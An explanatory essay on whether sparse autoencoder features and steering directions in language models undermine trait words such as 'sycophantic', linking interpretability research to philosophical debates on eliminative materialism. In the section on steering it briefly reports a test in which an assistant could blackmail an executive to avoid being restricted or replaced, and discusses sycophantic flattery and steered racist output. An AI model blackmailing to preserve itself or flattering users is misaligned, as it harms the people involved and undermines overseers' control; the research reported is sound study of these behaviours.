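# Whether features found in language models would eliminate or revise human trait words

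## Trait words, model features and the three possible outcomes

People who use and test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often describe the models' conduct in words for human character, such as "honest" or "sycophantic". Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what models do from their inner workings, can compare these words with what happens inside a model, and the two do not always match. The word "sycophantic" covers both agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user excessively, but Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that these correspond to separate patterns in a model's internal activity.

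There are three possible outcomes for the word "sycophantic". Perhaps nothing inside a model corresponds to it, and people should stop applying it to models. Perhaps it needs to be split into two words. Or perhaps it was a rough but correct description all along, and the finer patterns only show how the behaviour comes about. Choosing between these outcomes requires care about what people mean when they call a model sycophantic, and about how researchers arrive at the patterns they compare the word with.

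### What people use a trait word for

A trait word is an everyday word for a lasting tendency of character. Suppose someone calls a colleague honest. The word sums up things she has done, such as owning up to a mistake in the accounts. It also lets us predict that she will say a weak draft is weak if we ask her about it. People often go further and treat honesty as the reason she owned up. *Descriptive, Predictive and Explanatory Personality Research* (Mõttus, Wood and colleagues, 2020) likewise distinguishes three goals of personality science: description, prediction and explanation.

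A trait word can serve one purpose well and another badly. In *Causal Unity of Broader Traits is an Illusion*, Asendorpf (2016) argues that broad human traits are useful for describing and predicting people, but not for explaining how personality develops or what effects it has. *Evolutionary and differential psychology* also raises the worry that explanations based on broad personality traits are circular. If psychologists arrive at a trait by adding up a person's behaviours, the trait cannot explain those same behaviours.

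Ordinary speakers do seem to make the causal claim, though loosely. *How people explain their own and others' behavior* (Böhm and Pfister, 2015) proposes a theory of everyday explanation in which people trace actions to goals, goals to further goals or to temporary states such as emotions, and temporary states to dispositions, among other things. The disposition is therefore several steps removed from the action, and the theory doesn't require it to be one compact part of the person.

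"This model is sycophantic" can likewise be read as a summary, a prediction or a causal claim. As a summary, it might mean that the model gave in to mistaken users in 40 of 100 test conversations. As a prediction, it means that the next user can expect the same. As a causal claim, it means that something inside the model makes it give in. Discoveries about the model's insides bear directly on the causal claim and only indirectly on the other two. If people use the word only to summarise and predict, they can keep using it even if researchers find ten internal patterns where people expected one, provided the model keeps behaving as predicted. Anyone who argues from this mismatch to dropping the word therefore also has to show that the word implies a single inner cause. That is far from obvious, because everyday explanations are loose.

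### Activations, directions and steering

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, and these lists are called its activations. According to Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, each list in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, contains somewhere over 10,000 numbers.

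A list of 10,000 numbers is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions, and a direction is a fixed line in that space. Much interpretability work relies on the hypothesis that the properties a model represents vary along such lines, so that an activation further along the line for flattery represents more flattery. A space this large also has room for an enormous number of lines almost at right angles to one another, which would let a model represent many more properties separately than its lists have numbers. The hypothesis may not hold for every property. Vennemeyer and colleagues rely on it but leave open the possibility that the behaviours they study also have structure that no straight line captures.

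Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that flattery varies along the direction (1, 0). To measure how much flattery an activation contains, we multiply the activation by the direction entry by entry and add the results. The activation (4, 2) scores 4 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 4, while (1, 2) scores 1. The activation's second number doesn't affect the score because it is multiplied by 0.

Steering means adding or subtracting a direction while the model runs:

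h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the direction and α is a number the researcher picks. With α = 3, the activation (1, 2) becomes (4, 2), and the later layers process it as if the text had been much more flattering. A negative α has the opposite effect. Researchers steer to test whether a direction influences what the model writes next, because a direction might vary with flattery and have no such influence. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with a direction they had labelled "sycophantic praise", holding it at five times its highest observed value. They gave the model a message from a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Without steering, the model answered that the saying was old and well known, but with steering it told the user that the line was brilliant and its inventor an unmatched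 genius.

### Two ways of finding a direction

The simpler method is the difference in means. A researcher collects text in which the trait is present and text in which it is absent, runs both through the model, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it)

If sycophantic replies average (5, 2) and the others average (1, 2), then v, the difference between the averages, is (4, 0). Subtracting removes whatever the two sets of replies share, but it leaves accidental differences in place. If the sycophantic replies also happen to be longer, v will partly be a direction for length. Researchers take precautions against this. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged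 the activations for each emotion, subtracted the mean across all the emotions, and then removed the main directions of variation they had found in emotionally neutral text.

This method starts from a word, since someone has to decide which replies count as sycophantic before there is anything to average. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) started with 240 trait words, including "methodical" and "flippant", and computed directions for them from the activations of three models. The method will produce a direction for every word on the list, whether or not the word picks out anything unified.

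Several teams before Vennemeyer and colleagues had steered sycophancy successfully with a single direction, but this is weak evidence that sycophancy is a single thing. As Vennemeyer and colleagues point out, a direction averaged over examples of both flattery and false agreement will overlap with the direction for each, so steering along it changes both. Finding two directions is more informative, because examples of flattery and false agreement, labeled separately, could have produced the same direction.

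Dictionary learning goes about it differently. It takes a large stock of activations and looks for a long list of directions, the dictionary, such that a sum of just a few of them comes close to any given activation. The usual tool for this is a small network called a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, which has two steps:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The input x is one activation. The first line multiplies x by a table of learned numbers, W_e, and adds a learned constant, b_e. ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero. The output, f, is a list with one entry per feature. Most entries are zero, and a feature is active when its entry is above zero. The second line rebuilds the activation as x̂. Each column of W_d is a direction, and x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its entry in f, plus another learned constant, b_d. A feature is one direction in the dictionary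 together with the contexts in which it is active. Some papers call this a "latent".

Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make this quantity small, on average, over the stock of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared error on the left grows when the reconstruction is poor. The penalty on the right grows when many features are active, or when a few are strongly active, and λ sets how much accuracy the network should give up to keep f small. In the penalty, Templeton and colleagues also multiply each entry of f by the length of its direction. Otherwise the network could lower the penalty just by making the entries smaller and the directions longer. They trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance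 in the activations. The dictionaries don't capture the rest, which could be as much as 35%.

No trait word appears in that objective. Chalmers counts this as a major strength of the method, since it can find features that nobody thought to look for. Researchers name each feature afterwards by looking at the passages in which it is most active, often with a language model's help. Templeton and colleagues mostly found their features by feeding in prompts on a topic and checking which features were active. "Sycophantic praise" is their label for a direction that training had already produced.

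The dictionary's features, though, depend on the size and λ that researchers choose, so the dictionary shouldn't be treated as the model's own vocabulary. In a larger dictionary, one feature may split into several narrower ones (feature splitting), and a general feature may fail to activate where a narrower one activates instead (feature absorption). *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to try several sizes and pick the one that suits the task. The question of how many features a model has for a trait may have no answer unless the dictionary is specified.

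### How features and words can fail to match

Model features can fail to match trait words by dividing them, merging them or cutting across them. The table illustrates these differences with three invented features and three trait words.

| Invented feature | "sycophantic" | "dishonest" | "manipulative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lavish praise for the user | active | – | – |
| B: endorsing a user's claim against the model's own information | active | active in some cases | – |
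| C: wording an answer so that the user draws a false conclusion | – | active | active |

The "sycophantic" column shows a division, with two features for one word. The row for feature C shows a merger, with one feature for two English words. People distinguish lying to someone from manipulating them, but feature C covers both.

The middle cell is harder to handle. Without it, features A and B would fall under "sycophantic" and C under the other two words, so translation between words and features would still be possible. But feature B is also active in some cases of dishonesty, so it belongs under two words, each of which has another feature that the other lacks. As a result, the features cannbe sorted into the words, nor the words into the features. This cross-cutting challenges the vocabulary most, because we can't say that an old word covers two new ones, as we can when a word divides.

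### What each outcome would do to a sentence

Take "this model is sycophantic" and suppose the mismatch is real.

Elimination means no longer applying a trait word to models because nothing in them corresponds to it. The idea comes from eliminative materialism, the view that everyday psychology is a false theory and that the things it posits, such as beliefs, do not exist. On this outcome, "this model is sycophantic" would be false of every model, even those that flatter, just as "this house is haunted" is false of every house. An engineer would have to report the flattery in other terms.

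Revision keeps the word but changes how it is used. Speakers might narrow "sycophantic" to cover only false agreement, or divide it and say instead "this model gives in to false claims but does not flatter". They might also add new words beside it. Vennemeyer and colleagues recommend a form of revision, in which researchers treat sycophancy as a family of behaviours and test each one separately. Chalmers expects something similar for "belief" and "desire" in AI systems. He agrees with the philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland that these terms are crude, and proposes to engineer more precise ones over time.

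On the coarser-level reading, the sentence that ascribes the trait keeps its old meaning. It is true because several finer features together produce the pattern that the trait word describes, much as "the team defends well" can be true even if no single player does all the defending. The listener gives up only the expectation that a single feature produces the pattern.

The three outcomes give different answers about whether a model still has a trait after someone intervenes on it. Suppose a developer suppresses the direction for praise, and the model stops flattering but still endorses false claims. If "sycophantic" is a coarser-level description, the model is still sycophantic, though less so than before. If the word needs revision, the question of whether the model is sycophantic has to be split before anyone can answer it. If the word should be eliminated, the question never had a true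 answer. The outcome can also differ between trait words. For example, "sycophantic" could need dividing while "honest" survives as a coarse description.

### Representing a trait and having it

All of this assumes that the features concern the model's own conduct, but many may not. A model trained on novels needs to represent a character's cruelty internally to predict the next line well. A feature that is active whenever the text turns to a cruel stepfather represents cruelty without making the model cruel. Templeton and colleagues give a similar warning about their own features, distinguishing between knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying.

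Conversely, Chalmers observes that one can be sycophantic without activating the concept of sycophancy, or even without having it, because sycophancy seems more like a disposition or character trait than a concept. So a feature labelled "sycophancy" might mark either the model's grasp of the concept or the behaviour itself, and we can't tell which from the label.

Evidence from activating text mostly concerns representation. *From Representations to Behaviors*, for instance, which is *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) in full citation, reports a feature for agreeableness

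 that is active across expressions of empathy and compassion, and the trait-related features stayed on target after thorough rewording of the text. They track meaning, then, and not particular words. But that test measures what a feature picks up in a passage. How the model treats its users is a separate matter.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) distinguishes a feature's reading from its writing. A row of the encoder matrix W_e determines when the feature becomes active (reading), and a column of the decoder matrix W_d determines what it then adds to the model's computation (writing). In the open model Llama-3.1-8B, many features in the early layers specialise in recognising particular input tokens, and many in the late layers specialise in promoting particular output tokens. A label based on the passages that activate a feature describes only its reading.

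Steering tests whether a direction affects what a model does, and it sometimes shows that a direction representing a character's traits also shapes the model's own conduct. Sofroniew and colleagues built their emotion directions from stories about invented characters, yet the same directions changed what Claude did as an assistant. In a test where the assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being restricted or replaced, steering towards "desperate" made blackmail substantially more common, and steering towards "calm" made it less common. Features therefore can't be strictly sorted into those that represent characters' traits and those that shape the model's conduct.

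Even so, a successful steering experiment does not show that the model has the trait. A trait is a tendency to behave in some way without being forced, whereas steering shows how the model behaves when someone forces a feature's activation. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for hatred and slurs at twenty times its maximum activation, Claude produced racist abuse, but they note that this does not mean the model would do so in normal operation.

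A trait also has to last, and the emotion results give reason for caution about whether model features do. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their directions track whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, whoever is speaking. The directions for the present speaker's emotion are nearly at right angles to those for the other speaker's, but neither set is specific to the assistant, and replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave much the same result. The team also looked for a direction that would follow one character's emotion throughout a conversation, whether or not it was expressed. Their candidate did well on test dialogues but also responded to passages with little emotional content in ordinary documents, so they did not interpret it as a lasting state. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) concludes that representing fear does not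 amount to being in a state of fear, because a model can represent fear and assign it to a user or a fictional character. Character, on Zare's view, further requires a stable organisation of dispositions over time.

If a search for "sycophantic" turns up five features, and three of them are active only when the model processes flattery in other people's dialogue, then at most two could underlie the model's own sycophancy. Treating all five as evidence that the word covers several distinct traits would overstate the mismatch between the word and the features.

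## The argument for eliminating folk psychology and its application to traits

Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether science could show that people have no beliefs. Eliminating trait words for language models would require an argument of the same form. The closest precedent, like the work on features, started from the internal workings of an artificial neural network.

### Churchland's case against folk psychology

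Folk psychology is the everyday way of explaining and predicting people's behavior by their beliefs, desires, emotions and traits. Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argues that it is an empirical theory and quite probably false.

Folk psychology is called a theory because its explanations rely on general laws. When we say that Anna took an umbrella because she wanted to stay dry and believed that an umbrella would keep her dry, we rely on a rough law: if someone wants something, believes that a certain act will bring it about, and is able to do it, then she does it, unless she has conflicting desires or a better way of getting the same thing. Churchland writes out several such laws and points out that they have the same form as laws of physics. The laws of folk psychology relate the propositions that fill the blank in "believes that …",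 just as physical laws relate the numbers that fill the blank in "has a mass of … kilograms". Because a proposition fills the blank, philosophers call beliefs, desires, hopes and fears "propositional attitudes". On this account, we think beliefs exist because they explain conduct, much as chemists once thought phlogiston existed because it explained burning.

Churchland then assesses folk psychology like any other theory. It leaves much unexplained, including mental illness, sleep, differences in intelligence and the ability to catch a ball on the run. Learning is especially hard for it to explain, because it treats learning as the storing and handling of propositional attitudes, which infants first have to learn how to do. The theory has also stagnated. People once explained the wind and the sea by moods, and have since withdrawn such explanations from nearly everything except the higher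 animals. Even there, Churchland thinks, we explain one another hardly any better than Sophocles did. Finally, folk psychology fits badly with the neighbouring sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience already combine into one account of human beings, in which beliefs and desires have no visible place.

Churchland therefore expects neuroscience to displace folk psychology rather than reduce it smoothly. Temperature is a standard example of reduction. Physicists identified it with the mean kinetic energy of molecules, which meant that thermometers had been measuring something real. By contrast, chemists could not identify anything with the spirits that alchemists used to explain the properties of metals, because the alchemists' categories cut across those of the new chemistry. Still, Churchland concludes in his 1981 paper only that folk psychology is a serious candidate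 for elimination.

The complaint about unexplained phenomena is the weakest of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* reports defenders' reply that a theory can be incomplete without being radically false. Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, finds it plausible that people never meant everyday talk about minds to explain learning. Folk psychology also predicts conduct well, which would be odd if it were badly wrong. Churchland answers that a terrible theory can accompany a fairly successful practice. Alchemists, for example, had some control over their materials, but they owed it more to what they had learned as apprentices than to the theory of spirits.

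Churchland's paper hardly mentions traits. Under one of its sample laws, a person who wants something with all his heart, and learns that it is not so, will be shattered, "barring unusual strength of character". The trait there marks an exception to a law about attitudes. If we apply Churchland's complaints to trait words for language models, the only one that keeps its force is that the words fit poorly with what researchers find inside the models. Nobody proposed "sycophantic" to explain how a model learns grammar, and people have applied the word to models for only a few years, which is too short a time to call its use stagnant.

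### What an eliminativist has to show

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces eliminativism to two claims. Our concept of a mental state includes requirements that anything must meet to count as a state of that sort, and nothing comes close to meeting them. The requirements need not belong to a theory. Cherubs, for example, presumably play no part in any quasi-scientific theory, yet they do not exist. Denying that folk psychology is a theory is therefore not enough to answer the eliminativist.

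The words "comes close" matter a good deal. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, point out that Copernicus overturned much of what Ptolemy had taught about the planets without showing that there were no planets. They admit that they have no general rule for telling such cases from phlogiston, and that the verdict is a judgment call. (In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich went on to doubt that questions of this kind have a determinate answer at all.)

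An eliminativist about "sycophantic" would have to establish both that the word requires a particular thing to exist and that no such thing exists. Experiments address the second claim, so it is easy to assume without argument that the word requires whatever the experiments failed to find.

### Looking for a belief among four hidden units

According to Ramsey and colleagues, folk psychology treats beliefs and other propositional attitudes as functionally discrete, semantically interpretable and causally active. They call this set of claims propositional modularity.

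Beliefs are "functionally discrete" if a person can gain or lose one while the others stay the same. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. (Strictly, he must also have forgotten that something in the refrigerator starts the car, so beliefs come and go in small clusters.) Beliefs are "semantically interpretable" if each one is about something and has its effects because of what it is about.

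A belief that is causally active on one occasion can be inactive on another. Suppose Inspector Clouseau has heard the butler claim that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief would lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. According to common sense, he could have drawn that conclusion from the belief about the hotel, the belief about the train, or both, and there is normally a fact about which.

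Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small connectionist network, Network A, made of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. It had 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. They encoded each sentence as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the subject and eight for the rest, so "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on ten true sentences, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". The training algorithm adjusted the strengths of the connections, and a constant for each unit called its bias, until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for two sentences outside the training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

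In Network A, the information about any one sentence, such as "Dogs have fur," is scattered across the network. If every unit connects to every unit in the next tier, the network has 68 connections and five biases. Many of them play a role in every answer, and each helps to store information about many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information about dogs' fur, as opposed to cats' paws, played a part in a particular answer. Older psychological models of memory, by contrast, often gave each proposition its own node, which a researcher could delete without changing the others.

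A second network, B, learned the same 16 sentences as A plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differ in many places, and none of the differences is the extra belief. If beliefs were separate parts, one would expect B to look like A with something added. Ramsey and colleagues add that indefinitely many networks could store the information that dogs have fur, and that these would have nothing in common that one could state in terms of units and connections. Folk psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a group one can generalise about, but in connectionist terms the corresponding networks do not form such a group.

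Ramsey and colleagues conclude only that if networks of this sort turn out to give the best psychological account of human memory, then there are no beliefs. They do not argue that the networks do give the best account, and they accept that a reader who finds it preposterous to deny that there are beliefs may instead conclude that the networks are not the best account.

### Whether a scattered belief can still be a cause

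Some critics answer that the network and folk psychology don't compete. The network shows how a believer works, folk psychology describes what she believes, and the absence of visible symbols in the network is no evidence against that description. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, also conclude that the two are best understood as complementary theories. This reply doesn't refute the conditional, because Ramsey and colleagues had restricted it to networks that researchers propose as psychological theories, in competition with other psychological theories. But it does make the conditional harder to apply, because someone now has to show that a given network is a rival to the folk account and not a description of the underlying mechanism.

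Forster and Saidel also attack the conditional directly. They take it to rest on the idea that when the units and connections storing one item are active, every other item stored in them must be active too. Their counterexample is a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though that representation is distributed. A defender of the 1990 argument could reasonably question whether anything in such a network is both discrete and distributed, since the separable features may not be the scattered ones. But that dispute is about how particular networks work, whereas the original claim was that questions about individual beliefs in a distributed network make no sense.

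Clark, the philosopher who thinks folk psychology was never meant to explain learning, proposed a way to identify causes without locating any internal parts. A belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and calls the emergency services. She would not have called without believing there had been a crash, but she would have called without believing that cats have fur. Clark named the position "dog-legged realism" because it reaches the causes indirectly, in two steps. It first establishes that a being is a suitable candidate for having beliefs at all, and only then uses what the being would have done to separate the beliefs that caused an action from those that did not.

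Stich objects that the test fails when a person has a second belief that would have led to the same conclusion. Suppose that Clouseau's belief about the train actually led him to suspect the butler, but that without it he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. By Clark's test, the belief about the train would then count as having caused nothing, which is wrong. The objection seems sound, and a similar problem can arise in experiments on language models. If researchers suppress a feature for praise and the model keeps flattering because a second feature compensates, they would be wrong to infer that the first feature had no effect before it was suppressed. However, they can also check which features were active on the original occasion.

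### Whether folk psychology requires separate parts at all

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, challenges the requirement itself. On her reconstruction, the argument starts from the premise that the network has no separate part for each proposition, and infers that the representation of a particular proposition can't play a causal role in what the network does. Folk psychology holds that particular beliefs do play causal roles, so if human minds are networks of this kind, folk psychology is false. The first inference is unsupported, because a representation scattered over many connections may still have effects, and Ramsey and colleagues never argue that it can't.

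This reply doesn't quite answer their worry, which was about separate effects. Two beliefs stored in the same connections might both make a difference even if neither could have an effect without the other. Egan's further reply deals with this better. Geneticists treat the gene for sickle-cell anaemia as a distinct item with a distinct effect. The complex chemical structure that makes up the gene may have no distinct role in biochemistry and may not appear in its laws, but that doesn't undermine the claim that the gene causes the disease. By the same reasoning, beliefs can be discrete causes in psychology even if nothing discrete corresponds to them in a theory of networks.

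Egan calls her own reading of folk psychology "minimalist" because it holds that people take beliefs to be inner states with typical causes and effects, but share no view about how those states are built. Her evidence comes partly from developmental psychology. Children have the concepts of belief and desire by the age of six or seven, and nothing suggests that they also have opinions about mental architecture. Adults agree closely about who believes what while knowing next to nothing about what beliefs are made of. For everyday purposes, beliefs might as well be made of what Egan calls "mysterious soulstuff". The minimalist reading still excludes some cases. If Martians moved a robot's limbs and speech organs by remote control, the robot might behave exactly like a person, but its behaviour would not come from beliefs and desires of its own.

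Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, reaches a similar conclusion through a dilemma. Propositional modularity may mean only that something in the head implements beliefs, as paper transactions implement exchanges of money. Common sense may well assume that much, but no discovery about networks could refute it. Or propositional modularity may mean that the machinery has a part for each belief, perhaps with an inner structure like that of a sentence. Discoveries about networks could refute that, but nobody has shown that common sense assumes it. Bogdan also distinguishes people's skill at interpreting one another from their opinions about the mind, which are often silly. The skill doesn't depend on those opinions.

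All of these arguments rely on claims about what ordinary people assume, and Stich eventually lost patience with such claims, including his own. *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (Stich 1994), a review of Clark's work, argues that nobody can settle the content of folk psychology by reflection alone, any more than the content of people's naive ideas about physics, which turned out to be surprising when psychologists studied them. That counts against Egan and Bogdan as well as the 1990 paper. But it is a bigger problem for the eliminativist, who needs people to hold a quite specific view about inner parts. Egan needs only that people don't hold that view, and has at least some evidence that they don't.

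### From beliefs to traits

Ramsey and colleagues say their argument extends to all the other propositional attitudes, but traits are not propositional attitudes. A person can believe *that* the train is late but can't be honest *that* something is the case, so "semantically interpretable" has no obvious counterpart for traits. The idea that traits are discrete and causally active could still carry over.

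Ordinary talk seems to treat traits as causally active. If a shop assistant runs after a customer to return a banknote, we assume that there is an answer to whether she did it out of honesty or because the manager was watching, as we do in the Clouseau case. It is less clear that ordinary talk treats traits as discrete, since it would be strange for someone to wake from a nap having lost only her honesty.

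Psychologists and philosophers have given different accounts of what would make it true that the shop assistant acted out of honesty. Gordon Allport, one of the founders of personality psychology in the 1930s, held that a trait is a real structure in a person's nervous system that sets off and guides her behaviour. On this inner-cause view, there is a fact about whether that structure was at work when the assistant ran after the customer. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), compared traits to the brittleness of glass. For Ryle, saying that a man boasted from vanity means that he boasts or does something similar whenever he sees a chance of being admired, not that a hidden episode of vanity occurred just before the boast. In the shop assistant's case, Ryle would ask what she does when the manager is out. In the early 1980s the psychologists David Buss and Kenneth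 Craik proposed a still more modest account, the act-frequency approach, in which calling someone dominant summarises how often she has done dominant things over some period.

Suppose two language models give in to mistaken users equally often and on the same range of topics, but one feature causes all of this behaviour in the first model, while three features each cause part of it in the second. A follower of Allport must say that the models differ in character, because the second has either three traits where "sycophantic" suggests one, or no trait that fits the word. For Ryle, and for Buss and Craik, the models are equally sycophantic, and the number of features concerns only what causes the behaviour. On their accounts, the mismatch between the word and the features is no reason to eliminate or revise the word, because its meaning never required a single underlying feature.

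On Ryle's account, unlike the act-frequency account, a model could be sycophantic before its first conversation with a user, just as a glass can be brittle without ever having broken. The model's internals could then be useful evidence about what it will do. If one of the three features responds to questions about medicine and another to questions about history, the model might stop giving in to users on one subject but not the other, and "sycophantic" would be a poor guide to its behavior. But the word would then fail because of how the model behaves, and a good set of test conversations would expose the failure without anyone looking inside.

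People who use trait words are probably not just summarising behaviour. Egan notes that attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain behaviour, assumes that people treat beliefs, desires and lasting character traits as causes. She also points out that "because" appears to work the same way in "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health" as in "The fire started because the electrical system was overloaded". The same goes for "He owned up because he is honest". But her minimalism can be applied to traits as well as beliefs. People can think that something about the man made him own up without thinking that it is one thing, or that it sits in one place. This also fits the loose chain from actions through goals to dispositions that Böhm and Pfister describe. Internal mismatches would threaten a trait word only on a much more demanding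 version of the inner-cause view, in which each trait has its own separate part. Allport's view comes close to that, but there is little reason to think that people who call a chatbot sycophantic share it.

Churchland has a general objection to defences of this kind. An alchemist faced with modern chemistry could say that "ensouled by mercury" never referred to a spirit and just means being disposed to reflect light, to liquefy under heat, and so on. No chemical finding could refute this, so the alchemist could keep the old vocabulary. The same defence could rescue phlogiston or the four humours of medieval medicine, so its availability is no evidence that a vocabulary is any good.

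The objection is strong, and it shows that calling traits "only tendencies" doesn't settle whether to keep trait words. A word for a tendency can still fail if the acts it groups together don't go together, or if another vocabulary predicts them much better. But the objection doesn't show that trait words are in the same position as alchemy, which was replaced by a chemistry that could do far more. To replace trait words, a vocabulary of features would have to be better at predicting what models do. A poor match between the two vocabularies doesn't by itself favor either one.

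### From "no parts" to "the wrong parts"

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding propositions stored in separate, previously unnoticed parts of their network, Network A, would seriously undermine their argument. They left it to their critics to show that this was likely. Researchers studying features have since found something similar, though in language models and not in Network A.

The 1990 paper also discusses some critics' suggestion that the belief that dogs have fur might be the pattern across the hidden units when the network processes that sentence. In Network A the pattern is (21, 75, 73, 12), a point in four-dimensional space, just as a language model's activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last. A reader may have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but the network has the relevant pattern only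 while it processes the relevant sentence, and it can have only one pattern at a time. They also rejected the idea that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern, because all such dispositions depend on the same connections, and none can be active while the others are inactive.

Much of this argument does not apply to features. Dictionary learning treats an activation as a sum of features, so several can be active while the rest are idle. A feature's direction stays the same between conversations, whether or not the feature is active. Researchers can often say what a feature responds to, and they can subtract its direction and see what changes. They can therefore investigate whether a particular part of Claude 3 Sonnet played a role in a particular answer, a question Ramsey and colleagues thought senseless for Network A. For people, the argument also depends on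 the assumption that memory works like a certain kind of network. Language models don't require that assumption because they are networks, and researchers can examine them directly.

None of this shows that language models have beliefs. Many features represent a topic, a concept or a tone, and a feature for dogs is not the belief that dogs have fur. The features are also discrete only relative to a dictionary, and the dictionary leaves some of the activation unexplained. But a trait, unlike a belief, has no propositional content, so the lack of features for whole propositions matters less for traits. An eliminativist can no longer argue that "sycophantic" refers to nothing on the grounds that a language model is only an undifferentiated mass of connections.

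The remaining argument is that the model has parts, but they don't match our trait words. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for flattery and false agreement, both of which we call sycophancy, and a single feature may also correspond to two trait words. This argument is closer to Churchland's charge against the alchemists, whose categories cut across those of chemistry, than to anything in the 1990 paper. It is also weaker than the argument that there are no such parts, because if nothing inside could be a belief, then it's false that anyone believes anything. It is much less clear that we said anything false if several parts each correspond to some of what we call sycophancy.

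The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses arguments of this second sort separately and questions whether they count as eliminativism. Its example is the weed. Botanists have no use for the category, which is subjective and lumps together unrelated plants, but a gardener who complains about weeds is complaining about something real. The philosopher Paul Griffiths similarly argues that psychologists should stop using "emotion" as a scientific category, because quick automatic reactions such as fear almost certainly depend on very different mechanisms from states such as jealousy or shame. He doesn't conclude that nobody is ever afraid or jealous. Even his more limited conclusion is open to dispute, since many philosophers deny that scientists must drop a category just because it covers a mixed collection of things. By that standard, psychologists would have to give up the categories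 of memory and inference too.

If trait words are like "weed", an interpretability researcher might do well to stop sorting features under "dishonest", but a user could still truthfully warn people that a model is dishonest. Even if a trait word is wrong about a model's parts, the case for eliminating it would have to show that no combination of features comes close to what the word requires, not just that no single feature does. Clark argues that we should expect a capable system to look fragmentary inside. We require a wide range of abilities before we say that something knows what a rock is, and it is implausible that any single inner resource supplies them all. Brain damage can break up the recognition of faces or everyday objects in ways that nobody would have predicted from the words, and Clark does not think this threatens the words.

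## When a division comes from the method and not from the model

Finding five features for sycophancy is an argument against the word "sycophantic" only if the model has five corresponding parts. But the method's training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with little feature activity, and it doesn't require one feature for each property the model itself distinguishes. If training can split one property into several features, a trait word that corresponds to five features may still name one thing.

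### How one feature becomes three

Base64 is a way of writing computer files as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a feature that was active on base64 text. In a larger dictionary they found three instead: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary typed characters. Leask and colleagues give this as an example of feature splitting.

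Perhaps the model always represented the three kinds of base64 separately, and the smaller dictionary had too few features to separate them. Or perhaps the model represents "this is base64" as one general property, with finer properties added to it, and each of the three features in the larger dictionary includes the general property. Either way, we would expect three features with similar directions, so we can't tell from the list of features which explanation is right.

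*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes another possible cause. Some properties may occupy a plane or higher-dimensional space rather than a single line. If flattery varies in both warmth and exaggeration, for example, two features can describe every mixture, provided both can be active at once. If only one can be active at a time, the dictionary needs a separate direction for each mixture, so the number of directions depends on how finely the dictionary divides the plane, and it grows without limit as the allowed error shrinks.

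A dictionary with a few thousand features might have a single feature for flattery, while a much larger dictionary might have separate features for flattery about essays, business plans and looks. Someone who looked only at the larger dictionary would report that "flattery" divides into three.

### Stitching dictionaries together

To find out what a larger dictionary adds, Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching, a method for moving features from one dictionary into another. They used eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

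For each feature in a larger dictionary, Leask and colleagues looked for the closest direction in a smaller one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In GPT-2, they classed a feature as new if its best match scored below 0.7. Adding a new feature to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions. Adding a feature with a closer match tended to make them worse, because the smaller dictionary then represented the same information twice. For these features, they replaced the smaller dictionary's versions with the larger dictionary's.

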